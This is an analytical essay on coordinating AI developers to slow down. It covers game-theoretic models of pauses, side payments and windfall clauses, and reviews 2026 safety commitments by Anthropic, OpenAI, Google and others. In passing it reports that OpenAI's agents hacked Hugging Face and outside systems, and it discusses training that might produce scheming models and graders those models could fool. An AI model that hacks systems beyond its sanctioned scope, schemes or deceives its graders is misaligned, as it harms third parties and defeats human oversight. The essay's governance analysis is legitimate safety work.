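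Alexander calls the fallback Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the safety-minded companies race to widen their lead and agree among themselves to pause just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They then use their lead to make one system safe and release it before anybody else catches up. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that this amounts to the same plan as an openly domineering race for American supremacy, since in both, the people who consider themselves the good guys are meant to accelerate.

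Plan C also leaves the negotiation until late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even equally matched firms refuse to pause once capability is too far ahead of safety. By the time the companies negotiated, they would also have spent years trying to beat each other. Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander argued against a version of the unilateral pause that is too easy to criticize. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a limited, reversible pause. A frontier lab would stop its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It would define the pause to fit its own teams, offer to revise the definition with other companies and governments, and resume training if the others did not follow.

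If A tried this with its 3-month lead, a two-month pause would cut the lead to one month, and A would still be first if it had to restart. Alexander's comparison with disarmament does not fit that case well, because A would keep part of its lead. But two months gives rivals little time to decide on a pause of their own. By Gan's formula, an equally well-resourced rival three months behind would catch up in about 2.6 months, so A could not wait much longer. A developer with an 8-month lead could give rivals far more time.

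Irving also disputes that companies would find a conditional pause easier to accept. A company that signs one promises to act later on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, and companies rarely act on such evidence. This is a fair point about training methods, but the limited pause runs into the same difficulty later, when the lab must judge whether its rivals have followed before it decides to restart. The limited pause still has the advantage of giving the lab at least some time for safety work, whereas doubt about rivals can prevent a conditional pause from ever starting.

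Others doubt that any lab would follow one that paused alone. A commenter on *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* called such a pause a "one-time-only irreversible move" with very little chance of leading to a global one. According to a summary by Fudan University, an Anthropic report similarly concluded that a single lab would fall behind without achieving its safety aims, so it framed a pause as collective, conditional and verified. Mowshowitz replies that reasonable forms of stopping alone probably help even if the global pause fails.

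In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project applies Irving's order of events to countries. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations would follow. If they failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. A national pause would also remove A's immediate problem, because B would have to stop at the same time.

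According to a less familiar argument, known as "pausing from behind", the trailing developer would move first. If it cannot win, it should prefer to lose to a leader that has had time to be careful, so it stops and proves that it has stopped. The leader no longer has a pursuer and can slow down without being overtaken.

Roussel's model gives some support to the idea that the laggard would sign first. Suppose the lead is 0.1, a catastrophe's harm is twice the value of the prize (C = 2), and one side chooses after seeing what the other has done. If the leader pauses first, the laggard races, because it matches a pause only once C reaches 2.8. The leader foresees this, so it races too. If the laggard pauses first and cannot go back, the leader also pauses, because it matches a pause once C reaches 0.39. The laggard keeps its 27% chance of winning and avoids the 15% risk of catastrophe. It therefore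 does better by pausing first than in an open race, even though it would have broken a mutual promise to pause.

The agreement depends on the laggard being unable to restart. The leader's offer can be reversible because the leader is more inclined to keep a mutual pause, but a laggard that could restart would do so as soon as the leader had stopped. The laggard could make its pause hard to undo, for example by handing over computing power, but few companies would do this before the leader had promised anything.

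The other conditions are demanding too. The laggard must believe that it has no real chance of winning, prefer the leader's victory to a disaster, and expect little from a second-rate system. OpenAI and Google clearly have a chance. The Chinese developers have less of a chance, but they can sell models that are months behind the frontier, and some of them may not find an American victory tolerable. If several laggards are close enough to threaten the leader, all of them have to stop. The argument's original proponent mostly abandoned it in May 2026, doubting that AI would advance smoothly enough for the plan to work or that a short pause could solve alignment.

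Asking for conditional signatures first seems the most sensible of these approaches, as long as the threshold requires signatures from every developer that could overtake a signatory. Trying it carries almost no risk, but for the same reason a signature reveals little, since a company that expects the threshold not to be met can sign for the good publicity. If a pledge stalls because nobody believes the others mean it, a short pause by the leader would be more convincing than another signature. A pause would do much less to persuade a trailing developer that is holding out because it hopes to win.

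### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

Developers might find it easier to agree before they know their places. If a pledge would freeze the order for ten years, the B that was about to overtake A would lose 315 by signing, and A would gain 315. Two developers with an equal chance of ending up as A or B would expect to lose nothing by signing.

The same is true of the temptation to cheat. Suppose two players in Roussel's model are equally likely to end up 0.1 ahead or 0.1 behind. A player that averages the gains and risks of racing against a paused rival across both positions prefers to keep a mutual pause once C reaches about 1.4. For a player that knows it is behind, C must reach 2.8. If C is 2, both players would therefore promise to pause, but the one that ended up behind would want to break the promise. Early signing makes an agreement easier to reach, but the agreement still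 needs enforcement.

In the model by Bova and colleagues, developers mostly kept windfall promises they had made early. The winner pays for such a promise and can afford to. The result may not apply to a pause, which is hardest for the losing developer to accept.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have traded places often enough that none can be sure of its rank in six months, so they come close to the right conditions for an agreement. Agreement is harder for the Chinese developers, who already know that they are behind. Private knowledge is another obstacle, because a company with a much stronger unreleased model would rather freeze the rankings after releasing it than before. Its rivals might suspect this motive if it suddenly became eager to sign.

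A threshold can allow for some of this uncertainty by setting a rule for who must sign instead of naming companies. With a 5-month penalty, the pledge could take effect once every developer within 5 months of any signatory had signed, with the gaps measured on the day it takes effect. In the example, A and B would have to sign and C would not, whichever companies held those positions by then.

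## What have leading and trailing developers actually done?

No group of AI developers appears to have signed a pledge that would slow them down significantly and take effect only once enough rivals had joined. So far, developers have made weaker promises and public statements, and one company has imposed a delay on itself. These actions still allow a rough check on the models, which imply that a developer should be more willing to slow down when it is ahead, and that both leading and trailing developers should welcome an enforced slowdown that binds everyone.

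### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its best model trailed OpenAI's GPT-4. The policy defined AI Safety Levels and the protections a model would need at each one. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

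A trailing developer therefore made one of the strongest unilateral promises in the industry. But the developer gave up little at the time, because the models of 2023 were far from the levels that would have triggered a pause.

Anthropic dropped the commitment on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. By then Anthropic was much closer to the front but not clearly the leader. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had just taken first place on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI had begun the year with more than twice Anthropic's revenue.

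An Anthropic executive explained the decision by saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. From the example with A, B and C, we would expect a developer with close rivals to reason this way, and Anthropic gave up the promise as the dangerous capabilities it covered came nearer.

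Whether Anthropic broke its commitments depends on what it had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that the policy always contained language allowing Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The writer concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

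If the defense is right, the policy was a conditional pledge whose condition few people noticed. Such a pledge is poorly designed even if honest, because rivals who thought Anthropic would pause regardless of what they did had no reason to reciprocate.

*TIME* magazine reported that version 3.0 contained a narrower promise, that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promise applies only when Anthropic judges itself to be ahead, which fits the models in which a leader gives up some of its lead for safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". But Anthropic revised the policy four times in the five months after February, so a rival could not count on any particular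 wording for long.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals release

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all put exceptions in their safety frameworks that depend on what other developers do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whether the company adopts its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then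 be small.

These clauses work like a conditional pledge in reverse, because each company starts with its safeguards in place and may drop them if a rival behaves badly. One reckless developer, even one well behind the others, could therefore release them all from their promises. Similarly, in Polborn's model, the developer most desperate to win sets the standard for everyone.

The argument for such clauses is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to build a weapon, one company's refusal to answer the same question protects few people. The argument is much weaker for training methods that might produce scheming. A company that abandoned its precautions because a rival had none would add a new source of danger, even if the rival's model were already scheming.

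The clauses are also common to leading and trailing developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all adopted one, and each has led the field at some point since. Developers want to avoid being overtaken if they lead and falling further behind if they trail.

### Who called for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition.

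Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count of the signatures by company:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. Anthropic had by then overtaken OpenAI in revenue, so support was highest at the company with the most to lose from being overtaken. But Anthropic also recruits people who worry about AI, and they would probably have signed wherever the company ranked. The employee numbers come from LinkedIn and include people who do no research. Many Meta employees also signed, and only xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously absent.

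Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on September 12, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

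Anthropic committed unconditionally to the evaluators but made limits on speed depend on coordination. Giving an evaluator a desk and a laptop takes some staff time but need not delay a model. Anthropic was tied with OpenAI for first place on Artificial Analysis's index at the time, so almost any delay it accepted alone could have left it behind. One would expect a developer with no lead to divide its commitments this way.

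Amodei also recognized that an agreement among American companies can slow them down only by as much as their lead over China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if the companies slow down by more than that.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. A purely American slowdown limited to that lead would rarely provide more than half of the two years. The rest would require an agreement with China or a wider lead. Amodei supports restrictions on chip exports, which could widen the lead.

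The other companies answered within hours. Berkowitz reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", although xAI had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier development needed to be paced. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed working through. Google and xAI were both behind Anthropic and OpenAI at the time, so both leading and trailing developers endorsed slower development that day.

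That is consistent with the models, in which both sides gain from an enforceable joint slowdown. But none of the four had to give anything up by saying so. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other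 organizations, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. In this case, a leader moved first on a measure that required little of it, and a close rival followed within two months.

The companies' model releases showed less sign of restraint. Google released Gemini 4 Argon 18 days after Hassabis's statement and took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in November. The companies must have begun work on some of these before September, so the releases do not prove bad faith, but they show that a trailing developer can endorse a slowdown and use the time to catch up if nobody enforces one.

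### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor should check that the controls work. A committee of independent board members should oversee this process and make sure the company fixes the problems the auditors find.

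Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that governments might eventually write the measures into law, but committed to them regardless. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, notes that it has no timeline or penalties. It also doesn't limit the speed of development.

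The White House accord also has no participation threshold, so each signatory's promise stands whether or not its rivals keep theirs. The practices are probably not expensive, so signatories likely risk little by promising them unconditionally. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several were already in place at the six companies. Gan's model implies that developers would offset part of the benefit of better audits by moving faster.

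The accord's main author was reportedly Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose models were behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. He circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. The accord asks for audits but doesn't limit the pace of development, which suits a company trying to catch up. It also suits Nvidia, which sells chips to all the competitors and would presumably sell fewer if they slowed down.

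But the leaders signed too, and they may simply have taken what was available. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Sacks treated it as an accomplishment in itself. Zuckerberg also called it a start.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Neither company had a model close to the best, but both sell computing power to companies that do. No Chinese developer signed. On the day of the accord, Trump was resisting calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

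### Europe's code and China's promises

A year earlier, the European Union had asked many of the same companies to sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models and requires them to assess and reduce severe risks. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties come from the EU's AI Act, so a company that refuses must still show that it complies with the law in some other way.

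| Developer | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed, after its chief executive drafted it |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Signed | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Did not sign | Did not sign |

A developer's place in the race explains little of this. xAI signed only the safety chapter, weeks after its Grok 4 had reached the top of Artificial Analysis's index. It objected to the copyright rules, which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Meta, well behind after a disappointing release that spring, refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. But Mistral, a French company even further behind, signed the whole code.

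Meta then drafted the American accord, and Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code but not the American accord. Companies seem to have responded mainly to what each document required and who asked them to sign. A law backed the European code, so refusing to sign had a downside, while companies could stay out of the White House accord without legal consequences. This lends some support to the lesson of the Montreal Protocol that more players join when staying out is unattractive.

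Chinese developers have also made safety promises. Zhipu joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. In 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework, and Zhipu was not among them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organized by a Chinese industry alliance on matters such as safety teams, testing and transparency.

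None of these promises limits how fast a Chinese developer may advance or commits it to slowing down if American companies do. Berkowitz noted that when the American executives called for restraint in September, nothing similar was happening in China. This has two possible explanations in the models, and they are hard to tell apart. A developer that is far behind may want to keep its chance of catching up, or it may see no reason to offer restraint when it is not creating the greatest danger. Nobody seems to have made these companies a serious conditional offer, so their silence is not a refusal.

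### The leader slows down alone

Anthropic gave up more in November, when its Claude Fable 5.2 was in first place, about three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

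Anthropic's delay runs from November to January, and the company will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory. The delay does not depend on what OpenAI or Google do, although nine months earlier Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause unilaterally.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. How much six weeks matters to Anthropic depends on the size of its lead. The best score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 58 to 65 between October 27 and November 17. At that rate, a rival could close a three-point gap in much less than six weeks. However, scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, and Anthropic may have a wider lead in its unreleased work.

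Gan's formula for the chance of winning the later prize gives another estimate. Suppose three equal labs each have a 33% chance, and a six-week pretraining delay makes one lab arrive six weeks later. That lab's chance drops to 31% with Gan's value of κ, or to 20% if κ is 0.5 and arriving early is close to decisive. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

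METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei describes this as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Four such models a year would mean eight weeks of waiting, but researchers could use older models in the meantime. If other companies adopted the same rule, it would mainly affect the leader, since a trailing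 company's models might not advance the frontier.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a reason for a leader to act first that is missing from the race models, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. A safety measure can therefore help the leader recruit even before its rivals agree to anything.

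Amodei adds that this "works better if you are the leading company", because a leader has more power to pull others upward, but that it still works to some extent from behind. Amodei also admits that being ahead accelerates the field, so a company that races to the front to set an example speeds up the race. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company has less reason to accept the extra danger of racing to the front if it can set an example from second place or a tie for first.

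The evaluators are a good example of the mechanism, but using them required little sacrifice. Recruitment pressure may be too weak to make OpenAI or Google copy a six-week delay. Candidates might prefer a careful employer, but a company may also lose candidates if it falls out of first place.

Anthropic slowed down after taking the lead, but the lead may not have been the reason, because much else also changed between February and November. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, politicians began to threaten much stricter rules, and Sacks publicly challenged the company to act. Anthropic also raised $81 billion on the stock market on November 19, 11 days before the announcement, which made a delay easier to afford. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not panic, but we can't tell from one day's trading what they thought of the delay itself.

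### Do the leader's proposals protect its lead?

Critics had suspected Anthropic's motives since the first essay. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argued that Anthropic was winning the race and would benefit from all of its own proposals. In Karpf's view, the company wanted the government to require testing and auditing that it already did, so only its rivals would bear new costs. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was sincere but thought it came second to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was "not worried enough to delay going public". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) argued that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but "functions like a moat".

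Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of this charge, since its leader does best when both firms slow down and it keeps its lead. In his September essay, Amodei promises something close to that outcome, with time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so a trailing developer has good reason to read that phrase carefully.

But even the trailing developer in that model prefers an equal slowdown to an open race, so a rule can favor the leader and still leave everybody better off. Musk's and Hassabis's endorsements fit that reading better than the idea that the proposals serve only Anthropic, although endorsements are weak evidence because they are easy to give.

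The delay is better evidence, because a company that only wanted to protect its lead would not give up six weeks of it. Some of Amodei's November proposals would also be odd choices for such a company. One would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The leader would reach those thresholds first, so the rule could hold it back while others caught up. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, which would leave Anthropic exposed to stricter rules that it did not write.

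The criticism is more persuasive about enforcement. Karpf points out that supervisors work inside banks because governments require it and can impose large fines. Evaluators invited by a company may be paid much less than its staff and may hope to work there later. Karpf compares this arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the energy company's fraud. METR's freedom from a veto partly addresses this concern, but Anthropic can presumably still end the arrangement. If rivals share Karpf's doubts, Anthropic's evaluators will not give them the assurance that a conditional pledge needs.

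### Rank or founding mission?

Anthropic is the leader, and its founders started it to make AI safer, so comparing it with its rivals cannot show whether it slowed down because of its lead or its beliefs. There are too few other companies to separate these two explanations, and most of what they have signed would have required little sacrifice.

Following one company over time helps somewhat, because its mission changes less than its rank. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause when it was close to the front but not clearly ahead, and it accepted a real delay once it led. OpenAI shows a similar pattern. It spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, when no competitor had a model as good. By 2026 it was in a close race, and Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models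 began hacking outside systems.

Both histories fit the idea that a developer with a lead uses it for safety, but Google's history does not. Gemini 4 Carbon put Google in first place for up to three weeks this autumn, and the company announced no delay of its own. That period may have been too short for Google to feel it had a lead, or Google may be less worried than Anthropic.

Musk's changes of position are easier to explain by his company's rank. In March 2023, when xAI had no model, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would have stopped OpenAI and left everyone else free to catch up. xAI then entered the race and stayed out of calls for a slowdown until September 2026. But Musk had been warning about AI for years before 2023, so self-interest is not the only possible motive.

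Anthropic will face a harder test in January, when it has to decide whether to extend its delay, because OpenAI or Google may have overtaken it by then. Extending the delay after losing the lead would be stronger evidence of conviction than anything it did while leading.

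## Could payments bring in the side that loses most?

A developer that loses from a pledge might still sign if the developers that gain share some of their gains with it. This side payment can be money, technology, computing power or anything else the recipient values. It can work only if the developers' total gains exceed their total losses.

Developers A, B and C again have yearly profits of $60 billion, $25 billion and $15 billion. Suppose that the safety practice doesn't change their ranking but costs each of them a fixed $3 billion a year, and that the lower risk of disaster is worth 10% of each developer's profits.

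| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the lower risk, at 10% of profits | 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Cost of the practice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Net gain at 10% | +3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1 |
| Net gain at 8% | +1.8 | −1 | −1.8 | −1 |

If the lower risk is worth 10% of profits, A can pay B 0.5 and C 1.5 to cover their losses and still gain 1. At 8%, B and C lose 2.8 between them and A gains only 1.8, so A can't cover their losses. In general, payments can work only if the lower risk is worth more than nk/Π of profits, where n is the number of developers, k is the fixed cost to each, and Π is their total profits. In this example, that threshold is 9%.

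The laggards lose because the cost is the same for everyone while the benefit grows with profits. This values safety too narrowly, because it leaves out the lives saved. If each developer also valued the lives it might save at 2 a year, B would gain 1.5 and C would gain 0.5, and both would sign without being paid.

Paying everybody can also be wasteful. Suppose A and B could obtain 8 of the 10 percentage points alone. A would then pay B 1 and keep 0.8, and C would get 1.2 for nothing. Adding C would cost 3 but bring the three of them only 2 in extra safety, so A and B should leave C out unless it is close enough to overtake one of them.

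Bargaining can prevent a deal even when the total gain is positive. A can give up to 3 and must pay at least 2, which leaves 1 to bargain over. If B and C each hold out for another 0.6, A is better off racing. B and C also have a reason to exaggerate their losses from the practice, which A can't easily check.

### When the leader needs the money

When the lead is thin, the payment may have to go to the leader instead. Suppose A relies more than its rivals on the training methods that the pledge rules out, so the practice delays A by 5 months and the others by 1. A's 3-month lead over B becomes a 1-month deficit. A's profits drop to 25, and A is 35.5 worse off after the safety gain and the fixed cost. B gains 38, and C loses 1.5 as before.

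The total is still +1, because A and B have only traded places. But B now has to pay A 35.5 and C 1.5 to bring them in. That is 37 in all, about 18 times what A had to pay in the first case and more than half of B's new income. B would be promising this money before earning it. With an 8-month lead, A would stay in front and the original payments would be enough.

Few boards would approve either side of that deal. Adjusting the duties so that A keeps its place would probably be cheaper than compensating A for the loss.

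### Why promises of cash unravel

Suppose A pays B every year to give up a dangerous line of research, such as AI that automates AI research, while A continues it. If B starts 3 months behind, it will be 15 months behind after one year and 27 after two. B's chance of winning the later prize in a two-way race then falls from 44% to 25% after one year and 12% after two, according to Gan's formula with κ at 0.075.

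A pays because B might otherwise race and win. B's chance of winning falls each year, so the payment is worth less and less to A, and eventually A will stop paying. B can foresee this, and neither way of timing the last payment works. If A pays after B's last year of restraint, B is no longer a threat and A has no reason to pay. If A pays beforehand, B can take the money and race anyway. B would therefore rather resume racing while it still has a chance. A expects this, so it won't pay the year before either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, back to the first.

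A court could solve the problem by enforcing the contract. But countries have no such court, and an American court would presumably not enforce a contract that antitrust law forbids.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study a bargain that can hold without a court to enforce it. The laggard gives up research on one technology, and in return the leader shares discoveries in other areas. Unlike cash, this arrangement gives the leader a continuing reason to honor the deal, because the laggard keeps learning and could resume racing if the leader stopped sharing. Stafford and Trager name the idea after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

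They find that when the rewards for finishing first are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. To see why in a simplified example, suppose the prize is worth 100, and sharing technology costs A 15 in lost business and is worth 30 to B.

| B's distance behind A | B's chance if it races | A's gain from the bargain | B's gain from the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
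| 3 months | 44% | +29 | −14 |
| 15 months | 25% | +10 | +5 |
| 27 months | 12% | −3 | +18 |

When A leads by 3 months, B's chance of winning is too good to give up. When A leads by 27 months, it has so little to fear from B that it would rather keep its technology. Both gain from a deal when the lead is roughly 11 to 23 months. If B could cause an accident that hurt A, A would also have a reason to keep a more distant laggard out of the race, so the range would extend to longer leads.

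On these numbers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are too close together for the bargain, and the Chinese developers are just outside the range at the highest estimates of their lag. But if κ is 0.5, so that arriving first is close to decisive, the range shrinks to 1.7–3.5 months. The leader would then offer the bargain to a rival 3 months behind, which would accept, but not to one 10 months behind. Nobody knows κ well enough to say which rival the leader should approach.

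Stafford and Trager also find that neither side needs perfect monitoring. A laggard would risk losing the technology it receives if it cheated in secret, so it may decide not to. This finding is useful for a pledge about training methods.

The nuclear precedent is encouraging but disputed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised access to civilian nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and only nine countries have them today. Alliances and security guarantees also helped keep the number low. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a robust debate about whether the regime has done more harm than good, since civilian technology can also help a country build weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear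 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The problem is worse for AI, because a method that improves a harmless product may also improve the research that the laggard gave up.

Technology is also worthless as a payment if the laggard can take it anyway. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies distill American models (train their own on the outputs) and could steal algorithms. It concludes that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. A leader would therefore have to secure its discoveries before it could trade them.

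### Sharing the winner's profits

Under a windfall clause, developers promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits they make from AI to good causes. The winner pays after the race, so no developer has to raise the money during it. Bova and colleagues calculate how large the share must be in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, and their formulas give a surprisingly generous share for a leader with a thin lead.

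Let τ be the share donated and v the value of a donated dollar to a developer, compared with a dollar of its own winnings. The clause changes the winner's advantage from W to

W × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ + τv).

In the earlier example, the lead is 0.1 and W is 0.5. If v is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2 without an agreement. A promise to donate 87% of the prize cuts the winner's advantage from 0.5 to 0.1, so the leader can choose full safety and still win.

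| Expected payoff | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Both keep a promise of full safety | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Windfall clause, 87% donated | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The leader gives away most of the prize and still more than triples its payoff, because it becomes far more likely to have a prize to share. The laggard does better than under an enforced safety pledge. Nobody has to check the leader's safety work, since the leader now has its own reason to be careful.

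A leader with a lead of 0.5 would refuse. It already takes every precaution and wins, so the same clause would only reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.65. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. Two firms that don't yet know their capabilities, with W at 0.5 and μ, the maximum capability, at 2, would agree to donate everything if they valued a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. With more firms or a larger winner's advantage, they would agree even if they valued it somewhat less.

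The result depends heavily on v. If a developer cares nothing for the good causes, v is 0, so the formula leaves W unchanged and the clause does nothing for safety. Paying the loser directly would work even then. Suppose both developers care only about profit, W is 1, and the winner must pay the loser 45% of the prize. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and the laggard's from zero to 0.25. Shareholdings have a similar but weaker effect. Google, for example, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it gains something if Anthropic wins.

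However, the loser may fear losing something other than money. A rival's donations to charity won't reassure a government that fears domination by that rival. Bova and colleagues design the clause to take effect only if every competitor has signed, which removes the fear of being the only one to donate. They also acknowledge that a winner could become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money.

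### Computing power and safety findings

Sharing safety findings can increase the developers' total gain, while a payment only moves gains from one developer to another. If A shared research that cut the cost of the practice from 3 to 2 for both B and C, the total gain in the first example would rise from 1 to 3. B would sign without being paid, and A would need to pay C only 0.5. At 8%, where no payment was large enough without the shared research, the total would rise from −1 to +1.

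For a pledge to reduce scheming, A might share graders that are harder to fool or tests that detect concealment. Rivals have cooperated on safety under worse conditions. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security during the Cold War. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only on models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models because they feared regulators. A better grader also makes a better product, so a leader may not want to give it away.

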